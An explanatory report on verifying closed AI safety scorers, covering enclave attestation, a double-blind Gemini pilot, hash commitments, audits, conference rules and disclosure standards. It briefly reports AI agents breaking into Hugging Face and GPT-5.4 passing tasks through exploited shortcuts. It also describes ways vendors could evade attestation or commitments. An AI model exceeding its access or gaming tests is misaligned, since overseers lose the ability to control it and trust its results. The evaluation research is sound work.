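1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to make a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
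2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops.
3. Each layer of software computes the hash of the next layer before starting it, from the basic firmware up to the application.
4. The chip signs a report containing all the hashes. The report also includes a random number that the user has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
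5. The user compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. If they match, the user sends its secret data over an encrypted connection that only this enclave can read.

The hashes are useful only if the user knows which software they identify. Ideally the code is public, and anyone can build the program from it and get the same hash.

Two parties who distrust each other can share an enclave. Trask and colleagues use the example of two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Both read a short program that compares two numbers and outputs only which is larger. They check that the enclave is running that program, then send in their balances.

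Testing an AI model is harder because each side brings code that it doesn't want the other to read. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The tester can therefore approve code that it can't fully read.

Trask and colleagues, citing NVIDIA's measurements, say this protection adds less than 5% to the computation. They say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

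### The August 2026 pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first tests of this kind on a company's secret model. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap member of the Gemini family. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

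Google supplied the weights and the code that runs the model. The tests ran on Google's cloud, in an enclave with one NVIDIA H100 chip. PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined, collected each side's material and ran the code only after both sides had approved it. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset.

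OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the testers never saw Gemini's weights and that Google saw neither the prompts nor the replies. Only AVERI decrypted the replies from its test, and its staff judged them. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Nobody published a safety score, so the public learned that the method works on a small model but not how safe that model is.

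Trask and colleagues acknowledge that AVERI had to take some things on trust. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, so nobody outside Google could inspect all of it, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build uses Google's private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

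This last point weakens the guarantee a lot. An enclave's secrets are supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. Here the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model and wasn't supposed to see the prompts. There's no sign that Google cheated, and it would have risked a lot to get a few prompts. But a tester who didn't trust Google at all would want another company to host the enclave and verify the report.

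The pilot also shows how hard it is to tell which model is in the enclave. Trask and colleagues describe no check that the weights were the ones Google's customers use. A tester could get some evidence by sending a few hundred harmless prompts to both the enclave and the public service and comparing the replies. This would probably expose a very different model, but not one that differed only on dangerous requests.

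Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect such tests to matter most for highly sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity, where the prompts themselves could be dangerous.

### If the secret were the scorer

The pilot protected the target model and the prompts. People scored the replies, whereas AILuminate's official test uses a private group of models. A vendor could protect a scorer in the same way by loading the scorer's weights and instructions into the enclave. The researcher would send in the replies and get back the labels and a signed report containing the scorer's hash.

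The hash would serve as a version number that the vendor couldn't reuse for a different scorer, which would solve a problem that Perspective's users had for years. If a replicator later got different labels with the same hash, they would know that the scorer's files hadn't changed. The vendor would still have to supply the files, so an enclave wouldn't help if the vendor had deleted them.

The hash has to cover everything that affects the labels, and engineers can easily leave something out. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems in an enclave system that Meta built for WhatsApp. One was that the system loaded some settings after computing the hash. A malicious insider could have used those settings to run harmful code, and users would still have seen the correct hash.

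A scorer's rubric and threshold are also likely to be in a settings file. If the hash covers only the program, a vendor could rewrite the rubric between two studies and the attestation would still match.

The approved list of functions doesn't ensure accuracy either. It stops hidden code from leaking data, but a scorer that labelled every reply safe could be built entirely from approved functions, and attestation would correctly show that it had run.

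But an enclave could make a secret scorer easier to test. An auditor could send in replies that people had already labelled and get back only the number of agreements and disagreements. The vendor wouldn't see the replies, so it couldn't tune the scorer to them, and the auditor wouldn't see the scorer. A few hundred labelled replies from one target model, about half of them unsafe, would be enough to measure the scorer's sensitivity and specificity fairly precisely. The pilot didn't try this, but its tools would probably allow it.

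The vendor would also want to limit how many texts each customer could send. An enclave hides the weights but still returns labels, and someone with enough labels could train a model to imitate the scorer.

### Committing to a rubric before the test

Vendors can also use hashes without an enclave. Before a test, the vendor puts the rubric, the threshold and the scorer's version in a file and publishes the file's hash. This hash, called a cryptographic commitment, reveals nothing useful about the contents at the time, but it lets people check later whether the vendor has changed the file.

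SHA-256, a common way of computing hashes, turns "hello" into a 64-character hash beginning with 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one beginning with 185f8db3. It is designed so that nobody can find two files with the same hash, or work out a file from its hash except by guessing.

Suppose a vendor's file says that a reply about medicines is unsafe unless it tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist, and sets the threshold at 0.5. The vendor publishes the file's hash on 1 March and runs the test on 10 March. An important customer's chatbot gets 87%, and the vendor notices that a threshold of 0.7 would have given it 91%. If the vendor changes the threshold and later shows an auditor the edited file, its hash won't match the published one.

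But the vendor could leave the file unchanged and compute the published score with a threshold of 0.7 anyway. The hash would still match. To catch this, someone would need the scores for individual replies or an attested run. A matching hash also can't show that the rubric was good, only that it was the same on 10 March as on 1 March.

Commitments have some other weaknesses, most of which are easy to fix.

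- A short file may be easy to guess. If a competitor knew everything in the file except a threshold with two decimal places, it could compute the hash for all 101 values from 0 to 1 and see which one matched. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this.
- A vendor could commit to ten different rubrics and later reveal only the one that gave the best results. This resembles the problem of unpublished model versions on Chatbot Arena. A public register of every commitment for a study would show that there had been ten.
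- A scorer may run on another company's model. The vendor can then commit to its own instructions and the model's name, but not to weights that it has never had.

A researcher can commit to results as well as rubrics. Contreras could have published a separate hash for each of his 4,520 rows, covering the prompt, the reply, the label and a random string. The companies that hosted the target models may have logged the prompts and replies. Without the random string, they could work out a row's label by trying "safe" and "unsafe" and seeing which one gave the published hash.

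A reviewer could then choose 100 rows using a random number that nobody controlled, such as the result of a later lottery draw. Contreras would reveal only those rows, and the reviewer would check them against the hashes and label the replies by hand. If 5% of all the labels were wrong, the probability that the sample contained none of them would be

$$0.95^{100} = 0.006,$$

or less than 1%. Contreras couldn't swap awkward rows for better ones after learning which rows the reviewer had picked. Readers would also know that the sample was random, which is doubtful for the human check he published. The other 4,420 rows would stay secret.

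### Letting an auditor read the rubric

Someone has to read a rubric to find out whether it makes sense. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors with access to confidential material examine leading AI companies. A few members of the audit team would read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The company's board, and sometimes regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

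Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, based on how much auditors have to take the company's word for. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and level 4 would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet.

Their proposal is about companies that develop AI models, but a scorer should be much easier to audit than a whole company. An auditor could read the rubric and the instructions given to human raters in a few days. Some of the findings would fit in a sentence and reveal almost nothing of commercial value. For example, an auditor could tell readers of the Aymara study whether the scorer is a version of one of the 20 models in the ranking.

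The auditor also needs to know that the rubric they were given is the one the study used. If the vendor committed to a hash of the rubric before the study, the auditor can hash their copy and check that the two match. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change, and a new hash would be a clear sign that a scorer's audit had expired.

Readers have to trust an auditor whose evidence they can't see, so the auditor's independence matters a great deal. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside testers who work inside AI companies. Under the letter's conditions, the companies wouldn't own or govern the testers' organisations or have other significant business with them. No payment could depend on the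 findings. The testers would fully control what they write and be protected from retaliation for it.

The signatories also want testers to publish their findings and evidence. Companies could request only temporary redactions, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy or intellectual property. The time limit is important because a scorer vendor could claim its whole rubric as intellectual property. A limit would also fit the commercial reason for secrecy, which mostly ends when the vendor retires the scorer.

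AVERI's pilot, which came three weeks before the letter, meets some of these conditions. AVERI took no payment for the work and refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives. It does accept free use of models from several of those companies, including Google DeepMind. But it gave its findings to Google in confidence, and the public got only the method. That is reasonable for a trial of new technology, but it wouldn't be enough for an audit meant for readers to rely on.

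Several leading AI companies have recently promised to give outside testers access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that the results are useful. The distinction in its title also applies to audits of a scorer. An auditor could publish evidence without revealing the rubric, for example by reporting that two people labelled 300 random replies without seeing the scorer's labels, and that the scorer missed 14 of the 90 they called unsafe. A report that the auditors spent a week at the vendor's office and were satisfied would only show that they had access.

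An auditor can also be given too little access to answer the most important question. MINT Research describes an investigation for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. But the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training. Similarly, a scorer vendor could let an auditor read the rubric but not the labels used to train the scorer. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor asked to see and didn't get.

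### What each method proves

It is easiest to prove that a scorer's files stayed the same, harder to prove that a particular procedure ran, and hardest to prove that the procedure measures safety.

| Method | Did the stated procedure run? | Did it stay fixed? | Does it measure safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash published before the test | No evidence | Yes, for the files in the hash | No evidence |
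| Enclave with attestation | Yes, if the hash covers the weights, rubric and settings | Yes, for runs with the same hash | No evidence |
| Confidential inspection | Only for runs that the auditor watches or can trace in records | Only if the auditor can compare hashes or old records | Some, from reading the rubric |
| Blind human labels on a random sample | No evidence | Only if someone repeats the check | The most direct evidence, if the raters judge actual harm |

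A small vendor can and should publish a hash today, at almost no cost. If it could pay for only one more check, blind human labels would be a better choice than an enclave, because most readers have more reason to worry that a scorer is wrong than that its vendor secretly ran a different one. An enclave is worth setting up when the parties distrust each other or when the prompts are too dangerous to share.

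If the human raters apply the vendor's rubric, their labels show whether the scorer follows the rubric, but not whether replies that pass are safe. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what someone claims about an AI system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. AILuminate's disclaimer rule doesn't test the claim that a chatbot won't harm patients, and checking the scorer with a hash or enclave doesn't change that.

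To test that claim, doctors could read a few hundred of the replies that passed and count how many would endanger a patient. They could do this under a nondisclosure agreement and publish only the count.

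## What should reviewers ask for, and what claims can they accept?

Audits and enclaves work only if the vendor agrees to them. Journal and conference reviewers have more leverage because authors need their approval. They can ask for missing evidence before publication and for a weaker claim if the authors can't provide it.

### A proposal with three tiers

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, to require authors to list every safety claim in their paper, along with the evidence needed to check it and any remaining uncertainty. Each claim would go into one of three tiers.

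- Public. The authors release the prompts, code, rubric, data and version identifiers, with enough instructions to rerun the test. They can make the claim at full strength.
- Controlled. Publication would create a real risk, so the authors show the material to independent reviewers in confidence and publish a summary. The claim can be strong but must carry qualifications.
- Restricted. Even confidential reviewers can't see the material. The authors can mention the result as context, but can't use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. If a paper's main result is in this tier, NeurIPS wouldn't accept it as an empirical safety paper.

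They illustrate the controlled tier with an invented paper claiming that a model gives too little help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons to cross a danger threshold. The evidence is 2,400 secret prompts scored by LLM judges. A confidential panel reads the prompts and accepts the claim but adds that the judge disagreed with most human raters on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample. The authors hadn't allowed for those errors when they compared the result with the threshold.

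A closed scorer could fit any of the tiers. The public tier doesn't require the scorer's weights, so a team using a closed general model as its judge could qualify by publishing its rubric and prompts and naming the exact version. A vendor with a secret but harmless scoring system could use the controlled tier, where one expert might check it instead of the full panel of five to seven. If the vendor refuses that check, the claim falls in the restricted tier.

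This would treat some independent researchers worse than vendors. Aymara could show its scorer to a confidential reviewer and make a strong claim about the results. A student who paid Aymara for the same labels would have no rubric to show, so would end up in the restricted tier. Vendors could solve this by giving each release's rubric to a reviewing body once, so that any customer's paper could refer to it.

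The rule would cover only papers that argue for something like a deployment decision or the adequacy of a safety measure. These papers must also either concern a frontier model (one that took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations to train) or report tests of dangerous abilities. It's unclear whether the Aymara study would count, because Contreras doesn't recommend releasing or buying any model but suggests that current guardrails against impersonation are insufficient. Authors could avoid the extra work by deleting such claims and reporting only their scores, which would often improve the paper.

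### Objections and costs

One objection is that some test material is too dangerous to share. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that medical ethics boards already review confidential patient data, and that security experts examine software flaws before anyone publishes them. This is a good answer in principle, but their first trial of confidential review would cover at most five papers a year.

Confidential reviewers might also leak material or be too close to the companies they check. The proposal includes fixed three-year terms, access logs, and a ban on panel members reviewing anyone they have written a paper with in the past five years. These protections are sensible, but few people are qualified to serve, as the proposal acknowledges.

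Another objection is that a reproducible test can still fail to predict how a model behaves in real use. Authors would therefore have to state which version they tested and under what conditions. This wouldn't remove the uncertainty, but readers could see where it comes from.

The last two objections are that AI companies don't need a conference's approval and that strict rules would drive them away. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies value the legitimacy of peer review, and that readers can learn something about a claim when a company refuses to share the evidence even in confidence. On this view, losing a few papers would be acceptable.

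This reply is less convincing for companies that sell safety scores. Their customers may never look at conference proceedings, and a vendor can post a study online, as Contreras did. The proposal's own evidence also suggests that companies are becoming less willing to disclose information. It cites the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which the average score was 40 out of 100 and the large developers did worse than the year before. If vendors leave peer review, nobody will be able to ask them how they sampled replies for a human check. Accepting a vendor's paper, with its claims limited to what its service reported, would probably be better than excluding it.

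The paperwork would be fairly light. Most authors would need a few minutes to show that the rule doesn't apply to them, and the others might need several hours. Confidential review would take 40 to 60 hours per paper. But these estimates leave out the cost of collecting the evidence, which could be a serious problem for small teams. For example, enough human labels to test a scorer on 20 models would cost roughly $9,500.

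Reviewers should hesitate before demanding thousands of human labels from a student, but they can readily ask for a second scorer, which costs far less. Lushtaku and colleagues paid $0.25 per 1,000 judgements with the open model Gemma 4. At that rate, scoring all 4,520 Aymara replies would cost a little over a dollar. Their judgements compared two answers, and applying a long safety policy might cost more, but even at ten times the price the total would be about $11.

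### What conferences require now

The three tiers are a proposal, and the current rules are looser. Under NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026), authors must provide enough information for others to reproduce their results, but this can be a description instead of code. If they submit code that others can't run on its own, they have to explain why. One acceptable reason is that the code depends on paid software, such as a commercial simulator, that isn't the paper's scientific contribution.

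By analogy, a researcher who only uses a closed scorer could rely on this exception, but a vendor that presents its scorer as the contribution could not. Contreras presents Aymara's platform as a contribution of his paper. The existing rule is therefore easier on customers than on vendors, while the proposed tiers are easier on vendors.

NeurIPS also has a separate track for evaluations and datasets. Its *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) normally require working code when a paper's main contribution is an evaluation tool, and reviewers should reject the paper if the code is missing without a convincing reason. For a new benchmark, code is strongly encouraged. Reviewers must be able to open any new dataset, and authors can restrict access only for ethical or public-interest reasons. A vendor could therefore keep dangerous prompts behind an access check, but commercial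 secrecy wouldn't be a sufficient reason.

The Aymara study would be an awkward case on this track because its public software package runs but doesn't contain the scorer. A reviewer who treated the package as the tool's code would have checked almost nothing about how the tool scores replies.

NeurIPS's *Paper Checklist Guidelines* warn that the conference will reject, unread, any paper without a completed checklist on matters such as reproducibility. But the handbook tells reviewers that a "no" answer to some questions is typically not a reason to reject a paper, and that they should reward authors for being open about limitations. This gives authors some reason to admit that their scorer is closed.

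The rules on conflicts of interest are less helpful. NeurIPS requires authors to declare funding and financial interests from the previous 36 months, but only in the final version of an accepted paper. Reviewers see an anonymous version, so they may not know that an author owns the scorer. The final declaration can also omit an author's main employer, since the paper already names it. Readers might learn that an author works for a vendor but not that they co-founded it. Authors could tell the conference chairs about such an interest at submission, and the chairs could ask reviewers to check the scorer more strictly without naming anyone.

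ICML and ICLR, two other large machine-learning conferences, adopted the reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2019, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues. The checklist covered code and data in general, so adopting it didn't commit either conference to a rule on closed scorers.

Some forms mention the problem directly. For the STAI-X reproducibility check, authors mark each result as reproducible, partly reproducible or not reproducible, and note whether it depends on a hosted judge or an outside service that can change. They also state a tolerance for each result, for example that a rerun should come within two points of the published safety score.

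### What badges and reporting standards add

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, has badges for papers whose supporting material meets certain standards. sysartifacts' *Badges* gives the current definitions of three of them. "Artifacts Available" means the authors have put their material in a public archive. "Functional" means the material is documented, complete and usable, with evidence that it works properly. "Results Reproduced" means another team got the main results using at least some of the authors' material.

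A study with a closed scorer could earn all three badges. ETAPS's *Artifact Badges*, which follows the ACM system, defines an artifact as something the authors created for the study or the study produced. This includes the replies and labels, but not a scorer rented from another company. cTuning's (2017) guidance for artifact reviewers also lets authors leave out proprietary material if they document it and explain how to get it. They should include a substitute for any proprietary data.

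None of these badges requires an accuracy check designed for scorers. A second team could send the saved replies to the same service, get the same labels and earn the study a "Results Reproduced" badge, even if the labels were wrong. The badge would also stay on the paper after the service closed and nobody could repeat the work.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, is more specific about scoring. Three of its 28 criteria cover scoring by a model. Each criterion is worth one point, with half a point for partial compliance.

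- The report must name the scorer's base model. For full marks, it must also describe any changes to that model.
- It must describe the rubric and the scoring process. Full marks require an example of the scorer's prompt, which can be redacted, and an explanation of how the evaluators combined repeated scores.
- It must state whether anyone compared the scorer with human experts or another scorer. Full marks require a measure of agreement and the size of the comparison.

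STREAM's scoring criteria also work for general safety studies, though it wasn't designed for them. The Aymara study would get no points for the first criterion, because Contreras doesn't name the base model. It would get about half a point for the second, because he publishes the policies but not the scorer's prompt. It would get at least half a point for the third, because he reports Cohen's kappa and the sample size, and perhaps a full point if assessors overlooked that he doesn't state the rater's qualifications.

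A vendor with a closed scorer could do much more to help outsiders check its scores without publishing its weights or full instructions. McCaslin and colleagues let companies withhold sensitive details if an independent body sees them and confirms this in the report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several AI developers already share such details with government safety institutes. A small scoring company may have no contacts at these institutes.

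High marks on STREAM don't mean that a scorer is accurate. A report can get full marks on the third criterion without any comparison if it briefly explains why there wasn't one. STREAM is meant to assess how well companies report their tests, not how good the tests are, but a reviewer has to assess both.

### A minimum disclosure list

The following list combines the useful parts of these standards with the checks that a closed scorer needs most.

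| What authors should disclose | What others can then check | What authors can't claim without it |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer's name, exact version and dates of use | Whether a later difference could come from a change in the scorer | That others can reproduce the labels |
| The rubric, threshold and other instructions | Whether the scorer applied the published policy | That the score measures what its name suggests |
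| The score for every item | The averages, the uncertainty, and whether models failed on the same prompts | That small differences between models are real |
| The saved replies | Whether people or other scorers agree with the labels | Much beyond what this scorer reported |
| Human labels, the raters' qualifications and the sampling method | The scorer's sensitivity and specificity | That the scorer is accurate |
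| The scorer's errors for each target model | Whether it treats some models more harshly | That a close ranking reflects safety |
| Labels from a second, open scorer | Whether the result survives a change of scorer | That the result doesn't depend on the scorer |
| Funding and ownership | Who benefits from the result | That the evaluation is independent |

A paying customer can provide most of this without the vendor's help, except the exact version and any hidden instructions. If the vendor won't supply those, the authors can still give the dates and state what is missing.

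If the prompts have to stay secret, authors can still publish the labels, and reviewers can read the prompts and replies in confidence. The record-keeping needs little effort. For example, JudgeArena, the open-source tool from Lushtaku and colleagues, automatically saves each run's settings, software versions and a table of every judgement.

Human labeling takes the most work, so authors should concentrate their labels on the comparison they most want to make. Contreras spread his 226 labels too thinly to measure the scorer's errors on any one model. With nearly the same effort, he could have measured the scorer's specificity to within about five points on each of two models and made a much stronger claim about the difference between them.

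Human labels can change a result a lot. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a person would need. Automatic scores alone gave an estimate of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

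### From "this service gave these scores" to "this model is safer"

A reviewer can ask whether each claim in a paper would still be true if the scorer had mislabelled many of the replies. "Aymara's scorer gave Claude Haiku 3.5 a score of 86.2%" would still be true, because it only reports what the service did, so it doesn't need evidence about the scorer's errors. "Claude Haiku 3.5 is the safest of the 20 models" might be false, so it does need that evidence.

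The reviewer can then ask whether the claim would hold for different prompts and whether breaking the policy harms anyone, and should expect more evidence for each stronger claim.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This service scored model A higher than model B | Item scores, and the scorer's version and dates |
| A broke the policy less often than B on this test | The above, plus error rates for each model, or a gap too large for plausible errors to explain |
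| A generally breaks the policy less often than B | The above, plus repeated runs and new prompts that resemble real use |
| A is safer than B for users | The above, plus evidence that breaking the policy causes harm and that A isn't worse in ways the policy ignores |

OpenAI recommends that evaluators keep the tasks and scoring method fixed when they compare models. That is necessary for the second claim but not sufficient, because the same scorer can make different errors on different models.

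Reviewers should read the title, abstract and conclusion especially closely. Authors often describe their scores carefully in the results section but use words like "safer" or "vulnerability" in the parts that buyers and journalists read.

### Three claims from the Aymara study

Contreras writes that "Model selection directly shapes the risk profile of downstream applications." He bases this on average scores that range from 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Command R. He didn't test any applications, and his prompts are deliberately harder than most of what users type. But the gap between those two models is large enough to support a fairly strong claim about how they performed on his test.

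Suppose the two models were equally safe, and 13.8% of each model's replies were unsafe, as Claude's score implies. Even if the scorer caught every unsafe reply from Command R, it would also have to fail a share $f$ of that model's safe replies, where

$$0.138 + 0.862f = 0.476, \quad \text{so} \quad f = 0.39.$$

The scorer's false-alarm rate in the human check was about 6%. It would have to be more than six times as high for Command R to explain the whole gap. The published totals don't rule this out, since about four of the nine false alarms could have come from Command R, but it is unlikely. A reviewer could accept this version:

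> On Aymara's prompts, Claude Haiku 3.5 probably followed the ten policies more often than Command R did. The study can't rank the six highest-scoring models, and it didn't test how any model affects the safety of an application.

This claim is stronger than the original paper's in one respect, because the recalculated test finds a significant difference between these two models.

The study's second claim is that the average score of 24.3% on privacy and impersonation reveals "an industry-wide gap in handling identity-based risks". But at least one of the failures was only a made-up song lyric, so the evidence supports something narrower:

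Aymara's scorer passed 24.3% of the replies from 20 models to 22 prompts about privacy and impersonation. Some of the replies it failed were invented creative work, and the study doesn't report how many failed replies revealed private information or could help someone deceive others.

Contreras could support a stronger claim without collecting any new replies. The scorer failed about 333 of the 440 replies on this policy. Two people could sort these failed replies into leaks of personal information, help with deception, and harmless fiction, and he could publish the three totals without releasing any prompts. If most were leaks, his original wording would be much easier to defend.

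The third claim is that tools like Aymara allow "quantitative, customizable, and reproducible evaluations". The first two adjectives are fair, since the platform produces numbers and customers can write their own policies. The third isn't supported by this study. Running the published software call again would generate new prompts, and the scorer that labelled the new replies might have changed. A reviewer could ask for this instead:

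> Customers can use Aymara to generate and score tests based on their own policies. The published materials are not enough to reproduce the scores in this study.

To restore the word "reproducible", Aymara would have to number each release of the scorer and keep old releases available. Contreras would also have to let other researchers rescore the saved replies, in confidence if necessary, and report how closely the new labels match the originals.
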